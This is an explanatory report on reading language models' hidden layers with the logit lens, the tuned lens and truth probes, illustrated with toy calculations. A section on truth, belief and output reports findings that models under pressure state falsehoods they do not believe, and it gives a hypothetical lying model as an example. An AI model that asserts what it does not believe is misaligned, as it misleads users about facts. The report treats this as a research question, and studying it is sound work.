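# The logit lens and truth probes: reading factual knowledge, and factual mistakes, from a language model's hidden layers

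## How a language model answers a factual prompt, and what a probe is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Its knowledge is stored, in some form, in millions or billions of numerical weights learned during training, not in a database that it looks up. Interpretability researchers try to work out how those weights produce the answer, and two of their tools deal with factual knowledge. The logit lens uses only the model's own output layer to convert its internal state, partway through the computation, into a ranking of words. A truth probe is a small classifier trained on these internal states to separate true statements from false ones.

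### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Current chat assistants run on transformers, almost always decoder-only ones, which process text from left to right and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the open model Ministral-3-8B splits a sentence very close to the one above into "The", "E", "iff", "el", "Tower", "is", "located", "in", "the", "city", "of". Without "located", the prompt has ten tokens, three of which make up "Eiffel".

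For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Each layer of the model then updates these vectors in turn. *Week 1* of Northeastern University's interpretability course describes the result as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. The vector in each cell is a hidden state, and a researcher can record any of them for inspection. Ten tokens in a model with 28 layers produce 280 hidden states, in addition to the ten embeddings.

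Every layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each position, attention computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from that position and earlier ones. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that only attention moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe it as a kind of memory in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and contributes a fixed vector scaled by that response.

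Neither component overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. If h(ℓ) stands for the hidden state at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for the attention and MLP outputs at that layer, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and, after all L layers,

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This additive form matters for the logit lens because a hidden state from the middle of the model has as many entries as the final one and differs from it only by the updates still to come. It is therefore at least possible to feed the earlier state directly to the model's output step.

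In a model with no layers, the last vector would be the embedding of "of", so the prediction could reflect only how often each token follows "of" in general. Elhage and colleagues analyse this case and find that such a model can at best learn pair statistics, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To favour "Paris" over "London" here, a model needs information from earlier tokens to reach the final "of", and only attention can carry it there.

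Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. The first, the final norm, rescales it. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. RMSNorm divides every entry by the same number, so the division affects how confident the prediction is but does not change the order of the candidates.

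Next comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Writing u(v) for the row that belongs to token v, and N for the final norm, the score of that token is

logit(v) = u(v) · N(h(L)),

a dot product, which is large when the normalised hidden state points in the same direction as the row. Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, since its job is to score the next token, whereas the embedding represents the current one. Some models pass the logits through a further nonlinear cap; He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison for that reason.

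Softmax, finally, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ exp(logit(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Because of the exponential, only differences between logits count. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times its probability.

### Subject, relation, object

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) writes "Paris is the capital city of France" as ("Paris", "capital city of", "France"). The Eiffel Tower prompt gives the subject (the Eiffel Tower) and the relation (being in a city), and the model must supply the object, Paris. The same word can be the subject of one fact and the object of another, as Paris is in these two examples.

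This report often refers to two positions in the prompt. The subject position is the final token of the subject's name, here "Tower". The last position is the final token of the whole prompt, here "of", where the model predicts the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Tower" is the first position where the model can combine all the pieces of the name. At "iff", for example, it cannot yet use "el" or "Tower".

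The same restriction limits what the hidden states at the subject position can contain. They are identical whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was completed in the year", because later text cannot affect them. They may well contain the tower's city, height and designer, but they cannot indicate which of these facts will complete the prompt. Both the subject and the relation are available at the last position.

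Geva and colleagues note that the predicted token can be just the beginning of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington", and they count that piece as the answer. Most work on factual recall with these methods therefore examines the first token of a short answer, which suits capital cities and instruments better than explanations.

### What a probe is

The unembedding gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, but none of its rows was designed to score whether a statement is true. To find out whether a hidden state carries information about a property such as truth, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. They keep the language model's weights frozen, run it on many examples with known labels, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and fit the probe to predict the label.

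The commonest kind is linear. For a property with two values, such as true and false, it has the logistic form

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned number, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "true". The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe uses only h's position along that direction. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5; when it is 2, p is about 0.88; and when it is −2, p is about 0.12. Changing b shifts the position at which p crosses 0.5 and the probe's answer changes between "true" and "false".

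Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off and on the mix of examples. If nine statements in ten are true, a probe that calls everything true reaches 90%. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. Google's teaching page *Classification* describes AUROC as the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* adds that a perfectly inverted ranking gives 0 and that AUROC adjusts for unequal class sizes.

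Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.45 and 0.30, and two false ones 0.35 and 0.10. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as false, so its accuracy is 50%. But in three of the four possible pairs of one true and one false statement, the true statement has the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.2 would have raised the accuracy to 75%. Something similar can happen when a probe is used on a new topic, if its direction still ranks the statements fairly well but its threshold no longer fits.

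A good score on either measure shows that the property is decodable, meaning this kind of classifier can recover it from the hidden state. It does not show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways a successful probe can mislead. The probe may depend on something that merely correlates with the label. The information may be left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe with enough capacity can also fit noise.

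Researchers can partly address these problems. To check whether a probe has enough capacity to learn arbitrary labels, they train the same kind of probe on random labels, called a control task, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. They also prefer linear probes, because more flexible ones might compute the property themselves instead of finding it in the hidden state. To test whether the model uses the information, they can erase the probe's direction from the hidden state, replacing h with h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the erased component probably mattered, although the erasure may have damaged something else too. If nothing changes, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since it might take a form that a linear classifier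 can't detect.

### Truth, belief and output

Suppose a probe separates true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly. There are still at least three things it might be measuring.

The ground truth is how the world is, as recorded in the dataset's labels. The model's output is the answer it gives to a particular prompt. The model's belief is what it treats as true across contexts when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. The word "belief" is contentious, and *Truthful AI* (2021) found it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to systems like GPT-3. The working definition here concerns only consistent behaviour and makes no claim about experience.

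*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief in much the same way, as the model's answer to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the model's belief with ground truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. A model may therefore give a false answer because it is expressing a mistaken belief or because it is not conveying its belief, a distinction that *Representation Engineering* (2023) also makes.

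A model can hold a false belief and also give an answer that differs from that belief. Suppose a model consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. A user instructs it to answer the next question falsely and asks where the tower is, and it outputs "Rome". The ground truth is Paris, the belief is Lyon and the output is Rome, so a method that recovers a city from the hidden states could in principle return any of the three.

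Truth probes do not name cities, however. They give a verdict on a whole statement, and with only two verdicts available, truth, belief and output cannot all differ. This is how the same invented model, under the same instruction, would judge three statements:

| Statement | Ground truth | Model's belief | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | true | false | "true" |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon | false | true | "false" |
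| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | false | false | "true" |

The model tries to lie about Paris and Lyon but gives the correct reply. A probe that labels those two statements correctly might be tracking the truth or predicting the reply, and a researcher couldn't tell which from those two rows. For the Rome statement, the truth differs from the reply but matches the model's belief, so a correct label there could reflect either truth or belief. If a model is well informed and has no reason to lie, all three columns agree on every row, so even a perfect score doesn't show which one the probe is tracking.

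Language models often say things that contradict their beliefs. Ren and colleagues put models under pressure to make false statements, and the ten they list, all from early 2025 or before, lied in between 26.6% and 63.0% of cases. These figures are approximate, because an automated judge scored the responses and agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on a validation sample. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). If that pattern holds, larger models have beliefs that match the facts more often, which leaves researchers fewer statements they can use to tell a probe for belief from a probe for truth.

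When researchers read an answer from a hidden layer, they therefore need to ask at which layer and which position in the prompt it becomes readable. They also need to ask whether it matches the facts, what the model represents as true, or what the model is about to output.

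## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

The logit lens applies the model's output step, the final norm followed by the unembedding, to hidden states from earlier layers. The method and its name come from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2 by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. In *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the idea by asking what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at a given layer.

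### Leaving out the later layers

The derivation starts from the model's real output. With U for the unembedding, N for the final norm and the last hidden state written as the state after layer ℓ plus all later updates, it is

logits = U N( h(ℓ) + a(ℓ+1) + m(ℓ+1) + … + a(L) + m(L) ).

The lens sets all of those later updates to zero:

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( U N( h(ℓ) ) ).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens as what the model would output if every remaining attention and MLP component contributed nothing. At the last layer no components remain, so the lens must return the model's actual output, which gives researchers an easy way to check their code.

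No model ever runs with its later layers' updates set to zero, and zero is only one possible replacement for them. Belrose and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector on every prompt, the final norm and unembedding may depend on that vector. Without it, they receive an input unlike any they received in training, and the resulting words may mean little.

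The derivation also assumes that each attention or MLP component normalises only its own copy of the hidden state, not the running sum. Most current models have this "pre-norm" design. The older "post-norm" design normalises the running sum after each addition, so the last hidden state is no longer a plain sum. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network with the older design, had to adapt the lens by removing the later components' contributions while keeping their normalisations.

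The lens adds no parameters of its own. It uses the model's unembedding, which has about 80 million parameters in the largest GPT-2, all learned in the model's ordinary training. A researcher therefore needs no labelled examples and has nothing to fit. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes the resulting test as whether an intermediate state already lines up with the model's output space. A trained probe might learn from its training set that the Eiffel Tower goes with Paris. The lens has no training set, so if "Paris" ranks first, the association must come from the model. But because the lens cannot adapt, it will miss Paris if a layer encodes it in a direction that the unembedding doesn't associate with that word.

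### A worked example

Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries and its vocabulary has three words. The rows of the unembedding are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". The final norm is RMSNorm with all its learned factors equal to 1, so it divides a state by its root mean square. At the last position, the hidden state is (1, 1) after one layer, (3, 1) after the next and (7, 1) after the last.

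For the middle state, (3, 1), the calculation goes as follows. The root mean square is √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.24, and dividing by it gives (1.34, 0.45). The dot products with the three rows are 2.68 for "Paris", 0.89 for "Rome" and −1.79 for "the". Their exponentials are 14.63, 2.45 and 0.17, which add up to 17.25. The probability of "Paris" is therefore 14.63/17.25, or about 0.85. The same steps for all three states give:

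| Hidden state | Root mean square | Normalised state | Logits: Paris, Rome, the | Probabilities: Paris, Rome, the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2, 2, −2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 |
| (3, 1) | 2.24 | (1.34, 0.45) | 2.68, 0.89, −1.79 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 |
| (7, 1) | 5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8, 0.4, −1.6 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 |

After the first of these layers, two cities are the leading candidates, with equal probability. The next layer adds (2, 0) and raises the probability of "Paris" by 35 percentage points. The last layer adds (4, 0), twice as much in the same direction, but raises it by only 6 points. This is because the norm gives every state the same length, so only the direction matters, and (3, 1) already points mostly towards "Paris". However large the first entry became, the probability of "Paris" would never exceed about 0.93.

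### What changes without the norm

Some descriptions of the lens omit the final norm. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) mentions only the unembedding and the softmax, and the diagram in *PatchLens* labels only the unembedding matrix. In the example, leaving out the norm changes the logits for (3, 1) to 6, 2 and −4 and raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.85 to 0.98. For (7, 1), the probability becomes 0.99999. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the model appears far more certain than it is.

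In a real model this error grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the length of hidden states in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. A hidden state at layer 41 would therefore get logits almost five times as large as one at layer 5 that points in the same direction, and a plot would show rising confidence even though only the length had changed.

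Omitting the norm can also change which word ranks first, because the norm multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. Suppose the factors in the example were 0.25 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The state (3, 1) would become (0.34, 0.45) after normalisation, giving "Paris" a logit of 0.67 and "Rome" 0.89. The correct reading is "Rome", but a researcher who skipped the norm would read "Paris".

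A formula can also leave out the norm without being wrong. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how to multiply the learned factors, and LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, into the rows of the unembedding beforehand. Apart from a constant for each token, the only step left is then to divide by a single number. nostalgebraist's original plots also differ slightly from the formula above, because they use hidden states after normalisation but before the learned factors and constants are applied. Readings from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat the norm in the same way.

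### Following an answer through the layers

The lens produces a probability distribution over tens of thousands of tokens for every layer and position. Researchers usually display the results as a heatmap with layers on one axis and positions on the other. According to Lincroft and colleagues, each cell conventionally shows the most probable token and one number, such as its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution (how widely the probability is spread).

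The top token is the easiest to read, but a grid of top tokens doesn't show an answer rising from rank 20,000 to rank 2. The rank shows this rise, but not whether the answer is barely or far ahead of other tokens. The probability does show that, though it depends on the scale of the logits and often stays close to zero until the later layers.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to include when they calculate probabilities. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines language models as fake-news detectors, reports the probability of the answer letter both over the whole vocabulary and over the letters A and B alone, rescaled to sum to one. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary is often an ordinary word rather than a letter, and the restricted measure can make an answer look likely when it isn't. If A has a probability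 of 0.0002 and B has 0.0001, the restricted measure gives A 67%, although the lens shows no sign that the model is about to answer with either letter.

To compare whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final output p(L) and the reading p(ℓ) at layer ℓ:

KL = Σ p(L)(v) · ln( p(L)(v) / p(ℓ)(v) ), where the sum runs over every token v.

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the earlier one gives less probability to the tokens that the final output favours. In the Paris and Rome example, it falls from 0.40 to 0.017 and then to zero. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of how models use their depth, combines this measure with the overlap between the top few tokens at each layer and those of the final output.

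A single number per prompt, such as the first layer from which the answer stays on top, is often more convenient. Suppose the top tokens after the last six layers of a model are "the", "Paris", "France", "Paris", "Paris" and "Paris". The answer first appears in the second of these layers but stays on top only from the fourth, because "France" is on top in the third. Belrose and colleagues use the term "prediction depth" for the layer after which the top token no longer changes. They propose it as a measure of how difficult an example is for the model.

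The KL divergence and the prediction depth both compare earlier layers with the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. The ranks in nostalgebraist's plots are also for the model's final top guess, not the correct next token. If a model is going to answer "Lyon", these measures show when it settles on Lyon. A study of factual mistakes has to track the correct answer and the model's answer separately.

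### Answers of more than one token

The unembedding scores single tokens, and even the single word "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The lens also shows only the prediction for the next token, so later pieces of a name may not appear. Researchers therefore usually score a multi-token answer by its first token, as *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) does for questions with several correct answers.

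The convention of scoring only the first token works well when the possible answers begin differently, but when many begin the same way, a model can get credit without identifying the right one. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined a dataset of 47 relations often used for this kind of work. One relation links people to their universities, and 29 of its 69 universities begin with "University". The model they studied, OLMo-3-7B, predicted that token for 54 of 91 people. The convention counts each of these predictions as correct if the person's university begins that way, even if the model would have gone on to name the wrong one.

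Rohweder and colleagues also calculated the share of distinct answers in each relation that have the same first token as another answer. This share was 61% for people's mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, but it exceeded 25% in only 6 of the 47 relations. For most relations, then, the first token identifies the answer fairly well. They recommend that future evaluations score complete answers.

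Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that a reading of "black" could belong to "black hole" or "black coffee". To test how often a model can recover the whole concept from its first token, they gave five models the original prompt and the correct first token and let them continue. The models produced the rest of the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. But the prompt supplies much of the information in this test, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state contains the whole phrase when the lens returns only the first token.

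### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The 2020 post applies the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One of its test passages is the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the earliest layers, the top token is sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a shallow guess of the right general kind. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers give "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they give "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", before later layers give the correct "oregressive". After "175", however, an intermediate layer gives "million" and the final output is a comma, while the text has "billion".

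From there the distributions move gradually towards the final one. In most cases the model's eventual top guess already ranks high by the middle layers, and the later layers mainly reorder the leading candidates. nostalgebraist concludes that GPT-2 forms a fairly good guess somewhere in the middle and then refines it. These observations come from plots of a few passages, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

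GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens before the first layer returns roughly the input token. After a single layer, the input token is no longer top-ranked, and from then on the readings resemble guesses about the next token. This is the post's most surprising finding, since one might expect a gradual change from input to output across the layers.

An addendum qualifies this finding after readers pointed out that KL divergence gives different values in the two directions, so a large jump in one plot may look modest in another. The change after the first layer is still fast but much smaller when measured against the input instead of the output. The input token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high among 50,257 tokens, so the hidden state may still carry it.

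The "plasma" example suggests why that could matter. The prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma", then repeats it up to the last word, so a model can predict that word by copying it. GPT-2 predicts it correctly, but the lens ranks "plasma" low until the very last layers, even though the model must have kept some representation of the word to copy it. Later plots show that the layers preserve the word unusually well at its first occurrence. nostalgebraist guesses that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can retrieve them, but notes that the same layers do not preserve "G" and "PT" in the other passage, although the guess implies that they should.

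The lens was not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its hidden states arbitrarily at each layer, and the unembedding would then turn those states into nonsense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to pass on its input unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning unless there is some reason to change them. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. For example, splitting a change equally across ten layers cuts the total penalty to a tenth, because each layer incurs only a hundredth of the original penalty (10 × 0.01 = 0.1).

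These explanations are plausible but untested, and as the post acknowledges, they would predict that the input disappears gradually. They also can't be sufficient, because Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, which has residual connections too and, according to Heimersheim and Turner, was trained with weight decay.

The post also warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". One reason is that the unembedding hardly responds to some directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured its response in the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and found almost no response to about a dozen independent directions. Information stored there would hardly affect how the lens ranks words. Information can also be present without reaching the top of the list. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the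 lens at layer 20 on "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that hidden state into a prompt about the Colosseum's city, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state carried enough information to produce "Paris" despite its lower rank.

### Reading one component at a time

A hidden state is a sum, so researchers can also find which terms raise a given word's logit. In a technique called direct logit attribution, they project onto the vocabulary the output of a single MLP or a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, for example, uses this kind of projection to see whether attention and MLP outputs raise or lower the logits of possible answers.

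Without the final norm, the logit of "Paris" would be the dot product of its row with the whole sum, which equals the sum of that row's dot products with the separate terms. Some introductions, such as Wendler's *Direct logit attribution* (2024), leave out the norm to keep the method this simple. But the norm divides by a number that depends on all the terms together, so no term's contribution to the logit is fully independent of the others.

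The standard solution is to run the model normally, record the number s by which the final norm divided, and use it for every component. For RMSNorm, the share of component c in the logit of token v is then

share(c, v) = u(v) · (g ⊙ c) / s,

where g holds the norm's learned factors and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that treating s as a constant leaves the model's output unchanged. The shares of the embedding and all the components add up exactly to the logit.

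In the worked example, the final state (7, 1) is the sum of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and s is 5. The shares of these three terms in the logit of "Paris" are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. Although the last update's share is 1.6, removing it would lower the logit by only 0.12, from 2.80 to 2.68, because the remaining state (3, 1) is shorter and the norm would divide it by 2.24 instead of 5. The method divides up the logit correctly, but a component's share can be a poor guide to how much the logit would change without it.

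A state with two entries exaggerates the problem, since a single component seldom dominates a hidden state with hundreds or thousands of entries. The problem is still substantial in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of every attention head in GPT-2 Small in the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then measured each head's true effect by subtracting its output from the final hidden state and recomputing the logit. On average, the two figures differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model that they fine-tuned with a fixed number in place of each LayerNorm's division, which confirms that the norm causes it.

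Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the norm. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 that has unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Increasing its activity made the norm divide by a larger number, which moved all the logits closer together and made the model less certain without much change in how the candidate words ranked. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found that such neurons write almost exclusively into directions that the unembedding hardly responds to. Direct logit attribution would give such a neuron a share close to zero, even though the neuron changes the probability of the answer.

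The technique also measures only what a component adds directly to the final sum. Later layers use that output too, and what they compute from it can matter more than the direct contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how a later attention head may amplify an earlier head's contribution or cancel it, in which case the direct share can have the wrong sign. If an earlier head supplies information that only a later MLP converts into the direction of "Paris", the technique attributes the result to the MLP.

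## Where the readout fails, and the lenses built to correct it

A model's unembedding receives only the last hidden state, so training doesn't force the middle layers to encode "Paris" in the direction that the unembedding associates with that word. They can encode the city in any direction that later layers can use.

### Representational drift

In the worked example, the lens reads the state (3, 1) as "Paris" with a probability of 0.85. Rotating that state by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could rotate the vector back and recover the original exactly. The lens normalises the rotated state to (−0.45, 1.34) without undoing the rotation, which gives logits of −0.89 for "Paris", 2.68 for "Rome" and −0.89 for "the". It therefore reads the state as "Rome" with a probability of 0.95, and nothing in the output shows that this is wrong.

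Representational drift is a change, from layer to layer, in the directions that encode the same information. In real models it is messier than a simple rotation of the hidden states. Belrose and colleagues measured drift by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the entries of the hidden states vary together. In Pythia 12B, an open model, these matrices become steadily less alike as the number of layers between them grows. The last layer's matrix often differs sharply even from those just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, which reads every layer as if it used the last layer's directions.

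A few unusually large entries can also distort the reading. In Pythia 12B, two such "outlier dimensions" appear at layer 4 and vary so much that they dominate the covariance. Suppose the toy state (3, 1) had a third entry, and the rows for all three words had a weight of zero for it. If that entry is 0, the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90. If it is 30, the final norm divides by 17.4 instead of 1.8, so the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.42 and "Rome" gets 0.34. A later layer might cancel the 30 before the model answers, but the lens reads the state before then.

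Because of these problems, the logit lens reveals little in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a passage from a well-known machine-learning abstract. That test used a modified lens that kept the model's last layer in the readout, a change nostalgebraist had introduced to make the method work better on the GPT-Neo family. Belrose and colleagues also failed to get plausible predictions from BLOOM. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A researcher who saw "of" at the last position of the Eiffel Tower prompt would learn only which token the model had just received.

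Even where the lens gives plausible words, it can be biased, systematically giving some tokens more probability and others less than the model's final output does. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability is too low by a factor of about 16 for the tokens the model typically predicts. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

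Bias in the lens makes it risky to interpret a word's rising probability as growing support for that word inside the model. If the lens gives "Paris" too low a probability at layer 15 on every prompt, that probability will tend to rise in later layers whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gambler who could profit by betting against the lens, since its later corrections are predictable. Checking how the same word's probability changes on unrelated prompts is a partial remedy.

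### How many answers the lens misses

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the logit lens misses an answer that another method finds. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each step, they counted a model as committed to the correct answer if the logit lens gave the answer's token a probability above 0.3. They compared these results with those from *Patchscopes* (2024), a method that copies a hidden state into a chosen layer and position of another run of a model and interprets it from that run's output. The logit lens is the special case in which the state is copied into the last layer of the same model, leaving only the final norm and unembedding to apply.

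The lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of steps in the middle of the model and 74.7% at the last layer. The lens alone found the answer in 0.0% of cases in the middle and 1.5% at the last layer, so in almost all the disagreements Patchscopes found an answer that the lens had missed. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is a conservative measure of commitment.

Drift can't explain all of these misses, because the methods disagree as often at the last layer, where the logit lens returns the model's actual output and there is no drift to correct, as they do in the middle. More likely, the lens misses answers because it shows only what the model is about to write next. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B derives the minimum of an expression, 16, in its second step and states it in its third. The lens gives the answer a probability of 0.00 at the second step and 1.00 at the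 third. Patchscopes can make the opposite error, because its second run can do further computation on the state it receives and may work out an answer that the state didn't yet contain.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens in two steps. They replace the zero that stands in for all later updates with a constant vector b(ℓ), learned separately for each layer. They then multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix A(ℓ), which can rotate, stretch and mix its entries to match the directions used at the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

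tuned(h(ℓ)) = lens( A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ).

Training starts with A(ℓ) as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. It then adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output to the tuned lens's reading, averaged over ordinary text:

loss(ℓ) = average of KL( p(L) ‖ tuned(h(ℓ)) ).

The language model's weights stay frozen during training. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction, right or wrong, rather than the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not push the lens to learn things the model hasn't learned. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

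In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had consistently lower perplexity. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a prediction leaves open.) A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78), as one would expect if the matrix A(ℓ) mainly corrects for drift.

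The correction also made prediction depth, the layer after which the top token no longer changes, a better measure of how difficult an example is. If depth measures difficulty, the examples that Pythia 12B settles in later layers should also be the ones it learned later in training. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a higher correlation on three of these tasks but a negative one on two others, as low as −0.34.

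The correction, however, made little difference for Li and colleagues' question. The tuned lens gave the same result as the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark they checked. Both lenses are designed to predict the next token, so both would miss an answer that the model writes only later.

A trained readout might also depend on features that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested this by searching for the directions that most affect the tuned lens, one at a time and each at right angles to the previous ones. They erased each direction from the model's hidden states by setting the component along it to its average value, and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction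 had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

They also swapped in components from other texts and compared the resulting changes in the lens's reading and the model's output. In Pythia 160M, the two changes were somewhat more similar with the tuned lens than with the logit lens at every layer.

### Reading the present or predicting the future

These checks don't answer a more serious objection, that the tuned lens may predict what later layers will compute. In the toy model, suppose a middle layer holds the rotated state (−1, 3), and the rest of the model rotates it back to (3, 1) and then adds (4, 0), giving the final state (7, 1). A matrix that only undid the rotation would give "Paris" a probability of 0.85 and leave a KL divergence of 0.017 from the final output. Training can reduce that divergence to zero by also learning b = (4, 0). The lens would then give "Paris"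 a probability of 0.91 at the middle layer, before the model has added (4, 0).

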